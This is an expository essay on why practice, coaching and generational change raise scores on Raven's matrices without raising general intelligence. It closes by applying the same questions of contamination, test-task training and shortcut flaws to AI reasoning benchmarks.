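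Jendryczko and colleagues tested the anxiety explanation by asking participants before each matrix test how worried they felt. They then checked whether anxious people did worse on particular items than their overall ability would predict. This happened on six of the 13 items in the first sitting and on four in the second. They found no reliable evidence of it in later sittings. The largest gain coincided with a marked drop in the effect of anxiety, which fits the explanation. But scores kept rising until the fourth sitting, when anxiety no longer appeared to distort them.

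Other evidence also suggests that anxiety is not the main cause. Showing people the format of a test in advance makes them less anxious but hardly changes their scores (see the table above). Jendryczko and colleagues' participants had learned every rule and completed an exercise on each before their first sitting. They were therefore already fairly familiar with the task, and their gain of 0.72 cannot have come from discovering the rules. They must have become better at applying rules they already knew, and this improvement may have reduced their anxiety rather than resulted from it.

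If the second score were more accurate, it should also predict other things better. In Neaton's experiment, the students who took Raven's twice also took two other reasoning tests in the second session, one using number series and the other using sets of letters. Their first Raven's score correlated 0.47 with these tests and their second 0.56, a significant increase. But they took the second Raven's test on the same day as the other two, and people's scores tend to agree more closely within a day because they are equally tired or alert throughout. The control group, which took Raven's for the first time that day, had a correlation of 0.50, not significantly different from either figure. These results don't establish whether practice improved the test, but there is no sign that it made the ranking worse.

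A study of real applicants suggests the opposite. In *Retest Effects in Operational Selection Settings* (2005), people who repeated a cognitive ability test gained half a standard deviation. Among applicants with the same score, those who passed on the first attempt later did better academically than those who needed a second. Second scores may have included more test-specific skill, which would explain the difference. But some difference would appear even if nobody had learned anything, because an earlier fail is evidence of lower ability and makes the later pass more likely to be partly luck. The comparison shows that employers and universities should not treat the two passes as equivalent, but it cannot show why they differ.

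Sommer and Arendasy favour a version of the test-specific skill explanation that they call the strategy refinement hypothesis. People know several ways of tackling an item, some quicker or more reliable than others. When an item is fairly easy for them, with perhaps a 70% chance of success or better, they have enough attention left over to notice which approach worked and on what kind of item, so over time they choose better approaches. A hard item takes all their attention, so they learn little about how to solve the next one.

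This hypothesis predicts smaller retest gains after a computerised adaptive test, which the others do not obviously predict. An ordinary test gives everyone the same items, so able people find more of them easy and have more opportunities to refine their strategies. An adaptive test chooses items that each person has about an even chance of solving, which should leave everyone with few such opportunities. Arendasy and Sommer (2017), in *Reducing the effect size of the retest effect*, randomly assigned 960 people to five combinations of ordinary and adaptive tests, with about a month between sittings. Retest gains were substantially smaller when the first test was adaptive. People who took an ordinary test first still improved when the second was adaptive, presumably because they had already learned from the first.

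The hypothesis also explains why able people gain more from retesting, as Sommer and Arendasy say they do, but the evidence that they do is mixed. Pallentin and colleagues found no significant variation in how fast people improved across three sittings, and therefore no link with initial ability. The participants in *How to get really smart*, by contrast, varied greatly in how much they gained from retesting and training. The disagreement matters because unequal gains can distort a ranking.

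Outside the laboratory, people also differ in how much they prepare. Sommer and Arendasy report that test-takers with wealthier and better-educated parents had more access to test preparation in older studies but not in more recent ones, possibly because universities and companies now offer cheap or free materials. Free materials make gains more equal, but they raise everyone's score. Sommer and Arendasy accept this and recommend that test developers add harder items to compensate.

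### Whether practised scores still measure g

Psychologists agree that test scores rise with practice, but they have argued about how practice affects the relationship between those scores and g. Te Nijenhuis, van Vianen and van der Flier (2007), in *Score gains on g-loaded tests*, compared the retest gains on different tests with the tests' g loadings. They found the smallest gains on the tests with the highest loadings, and concluded that the gains were unrelated to g. They also found that training lowered the g loading of Raven's items.

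The first of these findings rests on the method of correlated vectors. The researcher records each test's g loading and average gain, then correlates the two across tests. If g alone had risen, the gain on each test would be proportional to its loading, and the correlation would be 1. If only test-specific skill had risen, the correlation would probably be negative, because the more of a test's variation g accounts for, the less of it can come from anything specific to the test.

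The difficulty is that a negative correlation does not rule out a real increase in g. Suppose that practice raises everyone's g by 0.25 standard deviations and also raises their specific skill on three tests by different amounts:

| Test | g loading | Gain from g | Gain from specific skill | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

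The correlation between the loadings and the total gains is exactly −1, although g has risen and accounts for 80% of the gain on test A. The correlation depends only on how gains differ between tests, not on how large they are, so larger differences in specific skill can hide an increase in g. The correlation can also be positive without any change in g. If complicated tests happen to have the most learnable tricks, people could gain most on the tests with the highest loadings just by learning those tricks. The method gives at best a hint about the source of a gain, and it is most useful when other evidence agrees with it.

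Arendasy and Sommer use a more demanding method and test for measurement invariance. A test is invariant when people of equal ability from different groups, or at different times, have the same expected score on each part of it. If a coach teaches only the addition rule, for example, coached people will do better on addition items than uncoached people who are equally good at the rest of the test, and the test is no longer invariant. Researchers look for such discrepancies by fitting a series of statistical models. The first requires only that the same abilities underlie the items in both groups, and later ones also require equal loadings and equal item difficulties. If adding a requirement makes the fit noticeably worse, that requirement probably does not hold.

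In their review, Sommer and Arendasy conclude that retesting and test preparation preserve measurement invariance and leave the relationship between the tests and g unchanged, but that the gains are limited to narrow, test-specific abilities. These conclusions seem hard to reconcile, since an invariant test should measure the same thing as before, and a higher score should therefore reflect a gain in what it measures.

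This is because the "ability" these models estimate from a matrix test is whatever the items have in common. That includes g, but also any skill that helps with matrices in general. If coaching makes every item easier by a similar amount, the estimated ability rises and the test still passes as invariant. A psychologist can tell that g has stayed the same only by giving people other kinds of test as well. Invariance is therefore good evidence that coaching has not affected some items more than others, but it is no evidence that people have become better at reasoning.

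Both sides therefore agree that a gain doesn't reflect a rise in g, which is the most important point for interpreting the gain. They disagree about whether a practised score is also a poorer indicator of g. Te Nijenhuis and colleagues found that training lowered g loadings, which implies that it is, but Sommer and Arendasy deny that conclusion.

Other experiments with matrices do not settle the matter. Krautter and colleagues found invariance across their four groups, but with only about 70 people in each, they could have detected only fairly large violations. *How to get really smart* found that the relative difficulty of the items changed between the test and the retest, and called it problematic to compare the two scores directly. Jendryczko and colleagues found that their model fitted significantly worse with each requirement they added, and once they required equal difficulties, it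 narrowly missed one of the usual standards for a good fit. They kept this requirement because they could not estimate gains without it, and pointed out that even correct models as large as theirs often fail such tests in samples of fewer than 400 people.

Both sides could be right about different kinds of training. Retaking a test gives everyone much the same short lesson, which should not change the loadings. A longer training programme may leave some people with far more skill than others, which would lower the loadings, as in the score model. The size of the gain does not seem to matter, since Schneider and colleagues' video produced a very large gain without any detectable loss of correlation.

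A safe policy for using the scores follows from what both sides accept. A psychologist can usually still rank people who have had similar preparation, but cannot compare a practised person's score with norms (tables of scores from a reference sample) if the people in that sample were taking the test for the first time.

### Training aimed at fluid reasoning itself

Other psychologists have tried to improve fluid reasoning itself, rather than performance on a particular kind of test, by training something it depends on. Working memory was the obvious candidate, and the usual exercise is the dual n-back task. The trainee follows two streams at once, typically positions on a screen and spoken letters, and responds whenever either matches what came n steps earlier. The program increases n as the trainee improves. The task looks nothing like a matrix item, so any later improvement on a matrix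 test would be hard to attribute to practice with matrices.

Jaeggi and colleagues reported such an improvement in 2008. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* describes how their participants trained for about 25 minutes a day on 8, 12, 17 or 19 days. Most of them took either Raven's advanced test or another matrix test before and after training. The trained groups improved more than the untrained ones, and training accounted for 7% of the variation. The control groups also took the test twice, so an ordinary retest gain cannot explain the difference.

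However, the control groups did nothing between the two tests. After weeks of demanding exercises, the trained participants may have expected to do better and tried harder than people who had only waited. The researchers also measured fluid reasoning only with matrices, so even a real gain could have been in a skill that helps with matrices, such as keeping several figures in mind, rather than in reasoning generally.

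Later experiments dealt with both problems. In *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence*, one group trained on the dual n-back task, a second trained just as seriously at following several moving objects on a screen, and a third did no training. The n-back group progressed from about three steps back to about five and kept much of the skill for more than six months. But it gained nothing on tests of fluid intelligence compared with either control group, and it did not improve even on other complex tests of working memory. Weak training cannot explain this result, because the group improved at the task nearly as much as Jaeggi and colleagues' participants had.

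*Dual N-Back Working Memory Training in Healthy Adults* reports a similar comparison in people aged 30 to 60, who trained for five weeks on either dual n-back or processing-speed exercises. People who trained more got better at the n-back task, but the n-back group did not improve more than the other group in working memory or fluid intelligence. The researchers used Bayesian statistics, which can provide evidence for the absence of an effect as well as for its presence, and found evidence that there was no effect.

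Meta-analyses of cognitive training in general show the same pattern. People improve on the tasks they train on and on closely related ones. On tests of other abilities, the benefit is small on average and falls to zero once researchers account for placebo effects and publication bias. This holds for every population and type of training examined. The score model earlier included a case where training raised g by 0.2 for every unit of s. For adults doing exercises over several weeks, the best current estimate of that number is about zero.

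## What the rise in Raven scores across generations shows

Raven scores can also rise when nobody is training for the test. During the twentieth century, each generation in industrialised countries did better on intelligence tests than the one before. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand who documented it in the 1980s. Others had noticed rising scores much earlier, but Pietschnig and Voracek (2015) recount in *One Century of Global IQ Gains* that mid-century researchers mostly attributed the rise to statistical artefacts or unrepresentative samples.

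The Flynn effect is a rise in the scores of whole populations. Unlike people who pay for coaching to raise their scores, most people in these populations had no particular interest in matrix puzzles. The effect is therefore a good test of whether a score's meaning can change without anyone targeting the score.

### How much scores rose

The most striking data come from the Netherlands, where young men took a wordless test based on Raven's matrices when they appeared before the draft board. The test stayed the same for decades and nearly every man of the right age took it, so neither easier items nor a change in who took it can explain a rise in scores. In *Solving the IQ Puzzle*, Flynn recalls receiving the figures in November 1984 and calls them a "bombshell".

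In 1987, Flynn published Raven scores for Dutch men, along with data from 13 other countries. The share of the Dutch men who solved more than 24 of the 40 items rose from 31% in 1952 to 82% in 1982. If scores follow a normal distribution, that cut-off was 0.49 standard deviations above the average in 1952 and 0.92 below it in 1982, so the average rose by about 1.4 standard deviations, or 21 IQ points, in thirty years. *Rising Scores on IQ Tests* gives the same rate, about seven points a decade, and adds that nobody knew whether people had become more intelligent or just better at taking tests.

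Few countries have data as good as these, and most have seen slower gains. Pietschnig and Voracek combined 271 samples from 31 countries, with almost four million people tested between 1909 and 2013. They estimated the following average gains:

| Type of test | What it asks for | IQ points gained per year |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid | Reasoning with almost no prior knowledge, as in Raven's matrices | 0.41 |
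| Spatial | Rotating shapes in the mind | 0.30 |
| Full-scale | A mixture of different abilities | 0.28 |
| Crystallised | Learned knowledge, such as vocabulary | 0.21 |

The ranking of the tests by gain surprised people as much as the size of the gains. Psychologists had regarded Raven's matrices as "culture-free" because they use no words and require no facts. If longer schooling or a changing culture was raising scores, vocabulary and arithmetic scores should have risen most and matrices scores least. Instead, scores rose fastest on the tests that were supposed to be unaffected by cultural change, as Fox and Mitchum (2013) note in *A Knowledge-Based Theory of Rising Scores on “Culture-Free” Tests*.

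This also happened outside rich countries. *IQ on the Rise* compared results from Embu, a rural area of Kenya, in 1984 and 1998, and again found the largest gains on Raven's matrices. The rate of increase varied over time. Fluid scores rose by 0.93 points a year between 1924 and 1935, 0.20 between 1938 and 1952, and 0.43 from then until 1985.

### Why the gains cannot all be intelligence

An IQ score compares a person with a reference sample, whose average the test's publisher sets at 100. To make his argument, Flynn took the scores at face value and scored one generation against another's reference sample.

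Applying recent norms to earlier generations gives absurd results. The encyclopedia article *Flynn effect* quotes a calculation by the psychologist Ulric Neisser that American children tested in 1932 would have averaged about 80 by 1990s standards. With the usual standard deviation of 15, a quarter of them would have scored below 70, a common threshold for intellectual disability. Fewer than one in 2,000 would have reached 130, which about one in 44 people reach today. Those children grew up to run farms, businesses and households, and plainly fewer than a quarter of them were intellectually disabled.

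The forward comparison is just as implausible. By the standards of 1952, about 27% of the Dutch conscripts of 1982 would have had an IQ of 130 or more, and scores above 150 would have become about 60 times as common. Flynn remarked that the Netherlands should then have been enjoying a cultural renaissance too great to overlook, but nobody had reported one. He concluded in 1987 that the tests measure a kind of abstract problem solving only weakly linked to intelligence.

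The argument depends entirely on the size of the gains. It refutes the claim that Dutch men in 1982 were on average 21 points more intelligent than Dutch men in 1952, but it can't rule out a real improvement of four or five points, which would have caused no renaissance and would be hard to notice in daily life. To test for a smaller improvement, researchers need to examine what makes up the scores.

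### How researchers test whether a score kept its meaning

A test can register a real rise in ability only if it works the same way for both generations. This is the condition of measurement invariance, and researchers who compare generations usually check it on a battery of subtests. They assume that each person's score on a subtest has the form

score = a + b × ability + error

Here a is the intercept, the score expected from someone at the reference level of ability, and b is the loading, the amount the score rises per unit of ability. The battery is invariant if each subtest's a and b are the same in both generations. The average gain on each subtest must then equal its b times the rise in average ability, so the same rise must explain the gains on all the subtests.

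Suppose three subtests have loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and ability rises by 0.5. Scores should rise by 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20. If the actual gains are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.70, the third subtest has become easier by 0.5 for reasons unrelated to the ability. Someone from the later generation will score 0.5 higher on it than an equally able person from the earlier one. Psychologists call this uniform bias, because the advantage is the same at every level of ability. If the loading had changed instead, the advantage would grow or shrink as ability increased.

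Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, ran this kind of check on five sets of data:

- the Dutch version of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a widely used battery, from 1967 to 1999
- the Dutch Differential Aptitude Test, from 1984 to 1995
- the RAKIT, a Dutch intelligence test for children, from 1982 to 1993
- results from Estonian schoolchildren in the 1930s and the 1990s, which Must and colleagues had published
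- results from Danish conscripts, which Teasdale and Owen had published.

They concluded that invariance between generations was untenable. Some subtests, though not all, showed uniform bias. Part of the gain was therefore specific to particular subtests, so the difference between two generations cannot be just a larger version of the difference between two people of the same age. Because other subtests showed no bias, the abilities that the subtests share may also have risen.

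A failure shows directly that people of equal measured ability got different scores, while a pass would have been weak evidence of better reasoning, as it was in the coaching experiments. However, none of the five data sets came from Raven's matrices, and a biased intercept doesn't show what people had learned.

### What changed in the way people solve matrices

Fox and Mitchum tried to identify it with a theory of how people match up the parts of a puzzle. Two letter puzzles adapted from theirs illustrate the theory.

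In the puzzle AB : CD :: AB : C_, the missing letter is D. The solver only has to match each letter with the same letter in the same place. The puzzle ABC : CAB :: DAD : BB_ is harder because matching letters by position doesn't work. Every letter appears twice within each half of the puzzle, so the blank must be a second A. Being "one of a pair" is a role A has in this puzzle, and nobody could work it out from knowing what an A is. The rule itself is familiar, since people use it to sort socks. Carpenter and colleagues called it the distribution of two values, and it is the rule behind Raven's hardest items.

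Fox and Mitchum sorted the rules of Raven's advanced test into three levels. At the lowest level, corresponding parts look alike and occupy the same place in their rows or columns. At the middle level, they share either appearance or place. At the highest level, they share neither, and only their role in the pattern connects them. Their theory is that people born more recently are more willing to treat a role as an unknown and keep searching for it after the obvious matches have failed. If so, later generations should have gained most on the highest-level items.

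To test this, they gathered pass rates on each of the 36 items for two groups born about fifty years apart. The earlier group was 2,256 young people in Britain, born around 1940, who were air force recruits, applicants for telephone engineering jobs or trainee teachers. The later group was 1,611 students in the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and South Africa, born around 1990. The groups had almost the same average score, 60% and 63% of items correct, so any difference would be in which items they solved.

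The later group did relatively better on the items that required more abstract matching. The correlation between an item's level of abstraction and the change in its pass rate was 0.60 (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.78). The number of rules in an item made almost no difference, with a correlation of −0.10. This counts against a simple improvement in working memory, which should have made items with many rules easier too.

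The comparison has obvious weaknesses. The earlier group was mostly male and British, while the later one was mostly female and came from four other countries. The earlier group also scored unusually well for its time, so it may not have been typical of its generation. The researchers had to assume that both groups saw the same shapes as the basic parts of each item. However, each of the five samples in the later group showed the same pattern when compared separately with the earlier group.

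In a second study, Fox and Mitchum used statistical models that accounted for how many rules people had inferred as well as whether their final answers were right. Among people with the same total score, those from the earlier generation had inferred more of the rules. A given score therefore reflected a different mix of correct and nearly correct answers in each generation, which violates invariance on Raven's test itself.

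This learned habit doesn't fit neatly into either part of the score model. It is broader than test-specific skill, because it should help on other tests of abstract relations. Flynn and the psychologist Lawrence Weiss gave the example of a child asked what dusk and dawn have in common. The child rejects several answers, such as that the sky is half-lit, before settling on the answer that both separate day from night. But people learn this habit, and a test of fluid reasoning is supposed to depend little on learning. Flynn suggested that people acquired it as work moved away from farms and factories and began to involve more symbols. Someone with the habit can solve more problems of a certain kind, but it is less clear how many such problems there are outside tests.

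### Practice without the test

Armstrong and Woodley (2013) treat the Flynn effect as analogous to the gains people make by retaking a test. In their rule-dependence model, tests differ in how far people can solve them by applying rules or shortcuts. A changing environment makes people better at using these rules, so their scores rise partly independently of general intelligence. Raven's matrices depend heavily on a few rules, which would explain why they are unusually sensitive to both retesting and the Flynn effect.

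This model can account for gains as large as those observed. Schneider and colleagues' short video about matrix rules raised scores by nearly as much as Dutch conscripts' scores rose in thirty years. But the conscripts had not watched a video, so the comparison does not prove that they had learned such rules.

The direct evidence for the model is thin. Armstrong and Woodley ranked tests by how much they depend on rules and found that this ranking correlated at about 0.60 with the size of the Flynn effect. The correlation rests on only 14 data points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.10 to 0.86. Abstract tests also tend to be rule-dependent, so a theory about abstraction, such as Fox and Mitchum's, would predict much the same correlation.

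Two other facts fit the analogy badly. Gains from retaking a matrix test level off after about three or four sittings, whereas fluid scores rose for most of a century. A defender could reply that each generation grew up with more exposure than the last, so the gains had no reason to level off. Vocabulary scores have also risen, although test-takers have no shortcut for working out what a word means. The model explains at most part of the Flynn effect, though that part may well matter most for matrices.

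If the gains were partly independent of general intelligence, they should be smaller on tests with higher g loadings. Jan te Nijenhuis and Henk van der Flier tested this in a 2013 meta-analysis and estimated a correlation of −0.38 between g loadings and gains. This is modest support, because a negative correlation can appear even when g has risen, as the example of the three tests with practice gains showed. Pietschnig and Voracek also cite individual studies with positive, negative and null results.

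Pietschnig and Voracek found larger gains on tests less closely related to g, but they ranked whole categories of tests, placing knowledge tests closest to g and fluid tests furthest from it. Their result therefore largely repeats the finding that fluid scores rose faster than knowledge scores. The ranking also conflicts with the traditional view that Raven's matrices are one of the best measures of g. Anyone who holds that view should either find the rise in matrix scores harder to dismiss or doubt that a test's high correlation with g within one generation shows what a change in scores between generations means.

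### The case that some of the rise was real

People in 2000 were better fed, healthier and had spent more years in school than people in 1900, which probably improved their reasoning at least somewhat. But it is hard to find evidence that distinguishes better reasoning from better test scores.

Pietschnig and Voracek have little doubt that schooling contributed. Knowledge scores rose, as expected if people learned more at school. Adults gained more than children on fluid and spatial tests, which fits the growth in secondary and higher education. Gains were also larger where income per person grew faster, except on fluid tests. But scores rose even among children too young for school, and substantial gains remained in studies that controlled for education. Pietschnig and Voracek conclude that better education cannot explain the large fluid gains.

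That conclusion depends on what schools teach. If schooling mainly adds knowledge, it should raise vocabulary scores more than matrix scores. If it also teaches children to look for abstract relations, it could have raised matrix scores considerably, as Fox and Mitchum's theory would allow. Schools would then have improved a real and useful skill, but not the untaught reasoning ability that the test was supposed to measure.

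Better nutrition and health may explain part of the rise. Full-scale scores rose by 0.72 points a year between the world wars but by only 0.21 during the Second World War, when many people went hungry. Pietschnig and Voracek mention poor nutrition and stress as possible reasons for the slowdown, though they did not test this. In several countries the spread of scores has also narrowed, mostly because fewer people score very low, as one would expect if the poorest children had become better fed. Fox and Mitchum reply that food supplements have fairly small effects on scores, and that improvements in nutrition do not match the rise well in time or place. The spread could equally have narrowed because fewer people lack some skill that matrices require.

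Falling exposure to lead is another possible cause, at least in the United States, where scores rose as blood lead levels fell. But lead cannot be the main cause, because gains should then have been strongest after countries phased out leaded petrol, and Pietschnig and Voracek found that gains slowed in recent decades.

Genetic change can't be the main cause of the rise in scores. Fox and Mitchum cite a study of 69,000 pairs of Norwegian brothers in which the Flynn effect appeared within families. Brothers have the same parents, so a change in the population's genes could not have produced that pattern.

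Some of the gain was almost certainly spurious. Raven's matrices are multiple-choice, and people have become more willing to guess. On an advanced test with eight options per item, guessing at eight unsolved items instead of leaving them blank adds one point on average. Pietschnig and Voracek report good evidence that guessing contributed to gains in both fluid reasoning and knowledge. Guessing cannot explain all of the gain, because scores were rising before multiple-choice tests became common.

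Their preferred explanation for the overall trend is what biologists call a slower life history, in which people in safer conditions mature later, have fewer children and invest more in each. The theory combines several influences, including education, family size, nutrition and disease, which makes it compatible with most of the evidence but also difficult to refute. They could check family size separately, using birth rates since 1960, and found that higher birth rates were associated with larger gains, the opposite of what they expected.

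Nobody has a credible estimate of how much of the rise in matrix scores came from better reasoning. The share is probably above zero, because schooling and health improved. Flynn's calculation and the failures of measurement invariance are good reasons to think it is well below 100%.

### Recent reversals

The rise has since slowed, and in some places scores have fallen. Gains in fluid scores dropped from 0.43 points a year before 1985 to 0.22 points a year between 1985 and 2013, and knowledge scores almost stopped rising after 1987. Pietschnig and Voracek cite studies that found gains had stopped in Norway and Sweden and scores had fallen in Denmark and Finland.

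Elizabeth Dworak, William Revelle and David Condon reported in 2023 on 394,378 adults in the United States who took a free online test between 2006 and 2018. Scores fell on matrix reasoning, letter and number series, and verbal reasoning, but rose on mental rotation of three-dimensional shapes. Unlike Dutch conscripts, these adults chose to take the test and had nothing at stake, so a change in who visited the website, or in how hard visitors tried, could account for some of the decline.

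Representative samples from German-speaking countries took Raven's standard test in 2001, 2011, 2018 and 2024. Average scores did not change between 2001 and 2011, then rose, at times by the equivalent of 11 IQ points a decade. These comparisons met the requirements for measurement invariance, unlike those of Wicherts and colleagues. On other tests in the same countries, whether scores rose or fell between 1996 and 2018 depended on the ability tested.

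People who regard the earlier rise as partly an artefact should be equally careful about interpreting the decline as a change in ability. If young adults now do worse on matrices than those of twenty years ago, they may reason less well, or they may have less practice with this kind of abstraction or less patience with tests.

### New norms and harder items

Test publishers have dealt with rising scores mainly by collecting new norms. They give the test to a new reference sample and set that sample's average score to 100. A Dutch conscript who solved as many items as the average man of 1952 would have an IQ of 100 by the 1952 norms but 79 by the 1982 norms.

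Correcting IQ scores for this rise matters because, as Pietschnig and Voracek note, a score can affect a child's entitlement to special education and, in some countries, whether a court may impose a death sentence. At the average gain they report, 0.28 points a year, norms that are twenty years old inflate scores by nearly six points. Someone who would score 70 on current norms would score about 76 on the old ones, which might put them above the cutoff for special education or legal protection.

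New norms do not help when a test has become too easy. Fox and Mitchum cite figures showing that, among people born around 1920, more than half the test takers solved only 11 of the 36 advanced items. In their own two groups, born around 1940 and 1990, at least 60% of test takers solved the average item. By the end of the century, many able adults were getting nearly everything right on Raven's standard test, which is easier, so it could no longer tell them apart. In 1998 its publishers brought out the Standard Progressive Matrices Plus, with harder items that restored the spread of scores at the top. Designers of AI benchmarks do much the same when they replace a version that systems have mastered.

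The harder version made the ranking of able adults informative again, but it could not restore what a given score used to mean. An IQ of 100 on new norms means only that a person is average for today. Neither new norms nor harder items can show how much the cohorts of Dutch conscripts who scored 21 points apart differed in reasoning. The new items are also still matrices, so they reward anyone who has learned to look for abstract relations.

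Rankings remained more valid because people of the same age in the same country have grown up with roughly similar schools, symbols and tests. Whatever these added to matrix scores, they added for most people, which is close to the case in the score model where everyone's test-specific skill rises equally. Fox and Mitchum's data give this some support. Items with more rules were harder for both generations to almost the same extent (the correlations between number of rules and pass rate were −0.68 and −0.70), so the test still ranked people largely by how well they handled the demands that Carpenter and colleagues had identified. When a ranking includes people with very different backgrounds, such as a grandparent and a grandchild tested at the same age, differences in test-specific skill can distort it.

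Goodhart and Campbell argued that measures lose validity because people put pressure on them. Hardly anyone put pressure on Raven's matrices, and conscripts had little reason to prepare for the draft board's test. The level of a score still lost its old meaning, because the test's designers had assumed that test-takers had a certain amount of experience with abstract patterns, and that amount changed.

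## How training changes what an AI reasoning score means

Dutch conscripts got better at matrix problems without anyone planning it, but AI developers choose what their systems practise, and can give a model more practice problems than a person could solve in a lifetime. A model's score on a reasoning test can rise for four reasons. The training data may have included the test's items, which AI researchers call contamination. The developer may have trained the model on problems of the same kind. The model may have found a shortcut, a flaw in the test that gives the answers away. Finally, the model may have become better at reasoning.

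Each cause predicts something different when researchers change the test:

| Why the score rose | New items of the same kind | Items with the question hidden | Other kinds of reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Score falls | Score may stay high | No gain |
| Training on the test task | Score holds | Score falls to chance | Depends on how far the skill transfers |
| Shortcut | Score holds, unless the new items lack the flaw | Score may stay high | No gain |
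| Better reasoning | Score holds | Score falls to chance | Gain |

A real score usually has several of these causes at once, so researchers mostly argue about how much each one contributes.

### Test items in the training data

Developers train language models on vast amounts of internet text, which includes published benchmarks and discussions of their answers, so they can contaminate a model by accident. They usually guard against this by searching the training data for strings of words that match test items and deleting the matches. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which reviews research on contamination, points out that this method can miss paraphrased items, which may share no long string with the original, and items that enter the training data through another dataset derived from the benchmark.

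Some developers check more carefully. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 problems from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for exact matches, near-duplicates and similarities in meaning. But even a perfect check of this sort only rules out overlap with particular problems. A developer could train a model on a million other problems that work the same way and still pass. Outsiders also can't repeat the check unless the developer publishes the training data.

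### Raven-style tests for machines

In *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (2018), Barrett, Hill and colleagues at DeepMind built a matrix test for machines. They noted that people can invalidate a Raven-style test by preparing too much, and thought the danger greater for neural networks, which are very good at memorising. So they controlled exactly how the test items differed from the training items.

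A program generates their dataset, Procedurally Generated Matrices (PGM), building each item from one to four "triples", each made up of a relation, an object and an attribute. The triple progression–shape–colour, for example, produces a matrix whose shapes get steadily darker or lighter. There are 29 possible triples. In the "neutral" version of the test, the training and test items draw on the same triples and differ only in the pictures. Another version holds back seven of the 29 triples from training. In a third, called extrapolation, the networks train on the lower half of the range of colours and sizes and are tested on the upper half.

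A network that Barrett and colleagues designed for the purpose got 62.6% of the neutral items right, against 12.5% for guessing, but only 19.0% of the unseen triples and 17.2% of the extrapolation items. When trained without rules about the colour of shapes, it did no better than guessing on items that needed one. The gap was wider for later networks. *Deep Learning Methods for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2022) lists one that scored 98.0% on the neutral items and 14.9% on extrapolation. Each version has 1.2 million training matrices, so the 98.0% is a fair measure of what Chollet calls local generalisation. A person with that score would almost certainly have coped with darker shapes. Yet only nine of the 32 methods in the survey's table had results for every version, and the neutral score was the one most researchers reported.

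On average, people solved 84.4% of the items in RAVEN, a 2019 dataset of 70,000 matrices. A network called CoPINet soon reached 91.4%, which its developers could present as superhuman. In 2021, Hu and colleagues trained networks on the eight answer options alone, and CoPINet scored 94.2%, slightly higher than it had with the matrix included.

The flaw was in how the program made the wrong options, which was to change one feature of the right answer at a time. Suppose the right answer is a large dark square. The wrong ones might then include a large dark triangle, a small dark square and a large pale square. Most of the options are large, most are dark and most are squares, so a network can find the right answer by picking the most common value of every feature. Hu and colleagues repaired the test by generating options in which the right answer no longer stands out in this way, and called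 the result I-RAVEN. Małkiński and Mańdziuk give the scores on both:

| Network | RAVEN (%) | I-RAVEN (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, answer options only | 71.9 | 12.2 |
| CoPINet, answer options only | 94.2 | 14.2 |
| CoPINet, whole item | 91.4 | 46.1 |
| LEN, whole item | 72.9 | 41.4 |
| NCD, whole item | 37.0 | 48.2 |
| SCL, whole item | 91.6 | 95.0 |

On I-RAVEN, the repaired test, networks that saw only the options fell to about the level of guessing. The repair also changed the ranking. CoPINet and SCL had scored about the same on RAVEN but were 49 points apart on I-RAVEN, while NCD went from far behind CoPINet to slightly ahead. In the score model, such changes occur when test-takers differ greatly in test-specific skill. RAVEN would therefore have misled even those who used it only to decide which network was better.

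SCL's result illustrates that a flaw in a test doesn't prove that every high scorer exploited it. Repairs can also be incomplete. On RAVEN-FAIR, another corrected version, a network that saw only the answer options still scored 17.2%. Even a network that scores 95% on I-RAVEN has trained on tens of thousands of matrices that follow the same few rules.

### Equal training for every model

Developers don't usually train language models on a benchmark's official practice set, so it is much harder to know how far a model has been prepared for the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) found a way to estimate this in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They use "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about a test while training a model. For example, a developer might add question-and-answer data to the training text, or choose the mix of training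 text based on how well trial models do on benchmarks. They regard this as legitimate, or at least unavoidable.

They tested 56 models on two benchmarks, MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many school and professional subjects, and GSM8K, which has grade-school maths problems in words. All were base models, meaning that their developers had not yet tuned them to follow instructions. The researchers divided them into models from before and after November 2023, when developers' reports began to mention practices of this kind. Larger models with more training data naturally do better, so they fitted an equation that allows for the amount of computation spent on training:

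accuracy = chance + α × max(0, log(computation) − threshold) + θ × new + error

Here "new" is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computation. It was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The older models, some of which had scored no better than guessing, improved far more than the newer ones, and the newer models' lead disappeared. To check that their method could detect preparation, the researchers also trained one set of older models on the task and left an identical set alone. The trained set led by about 9 and 22 points, and training both sets removed those leads.

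Another experiment makes it unlikely that contamination explains the newer models' original lead. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues took two benchmarks on which newer models had no significant lead: ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to Chollet's ARC, and HellaSwag, which asks how a short scene continues. Evaluators usually score both by checking which answer a model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the text, without listing the options. The researchers rewrote both as multiple-choice questions in the style of MMLU.

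| Benchmark | Newer models' lead (points) | Gap after equal training (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge, as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

A model that had memorised the questions should have had an advantage in the original format too. The newer models were apparently better at the multiple-choice format itself. When the researchers ran MMLU without listing the options, the newer models' lead shrank to less than one point. So they did not necessarily know more than the older models.

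The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. Training on six hundred thousand maths problems might well teach a model some maths, and the newer models might have learned the same maths earlier. The lead would then disappear after equal training even though it had reflected a real difference in ability. Equal training shows that developers could have produced the lead by training on the task with little compute, but not whether that training taught the models anything more widely useful.

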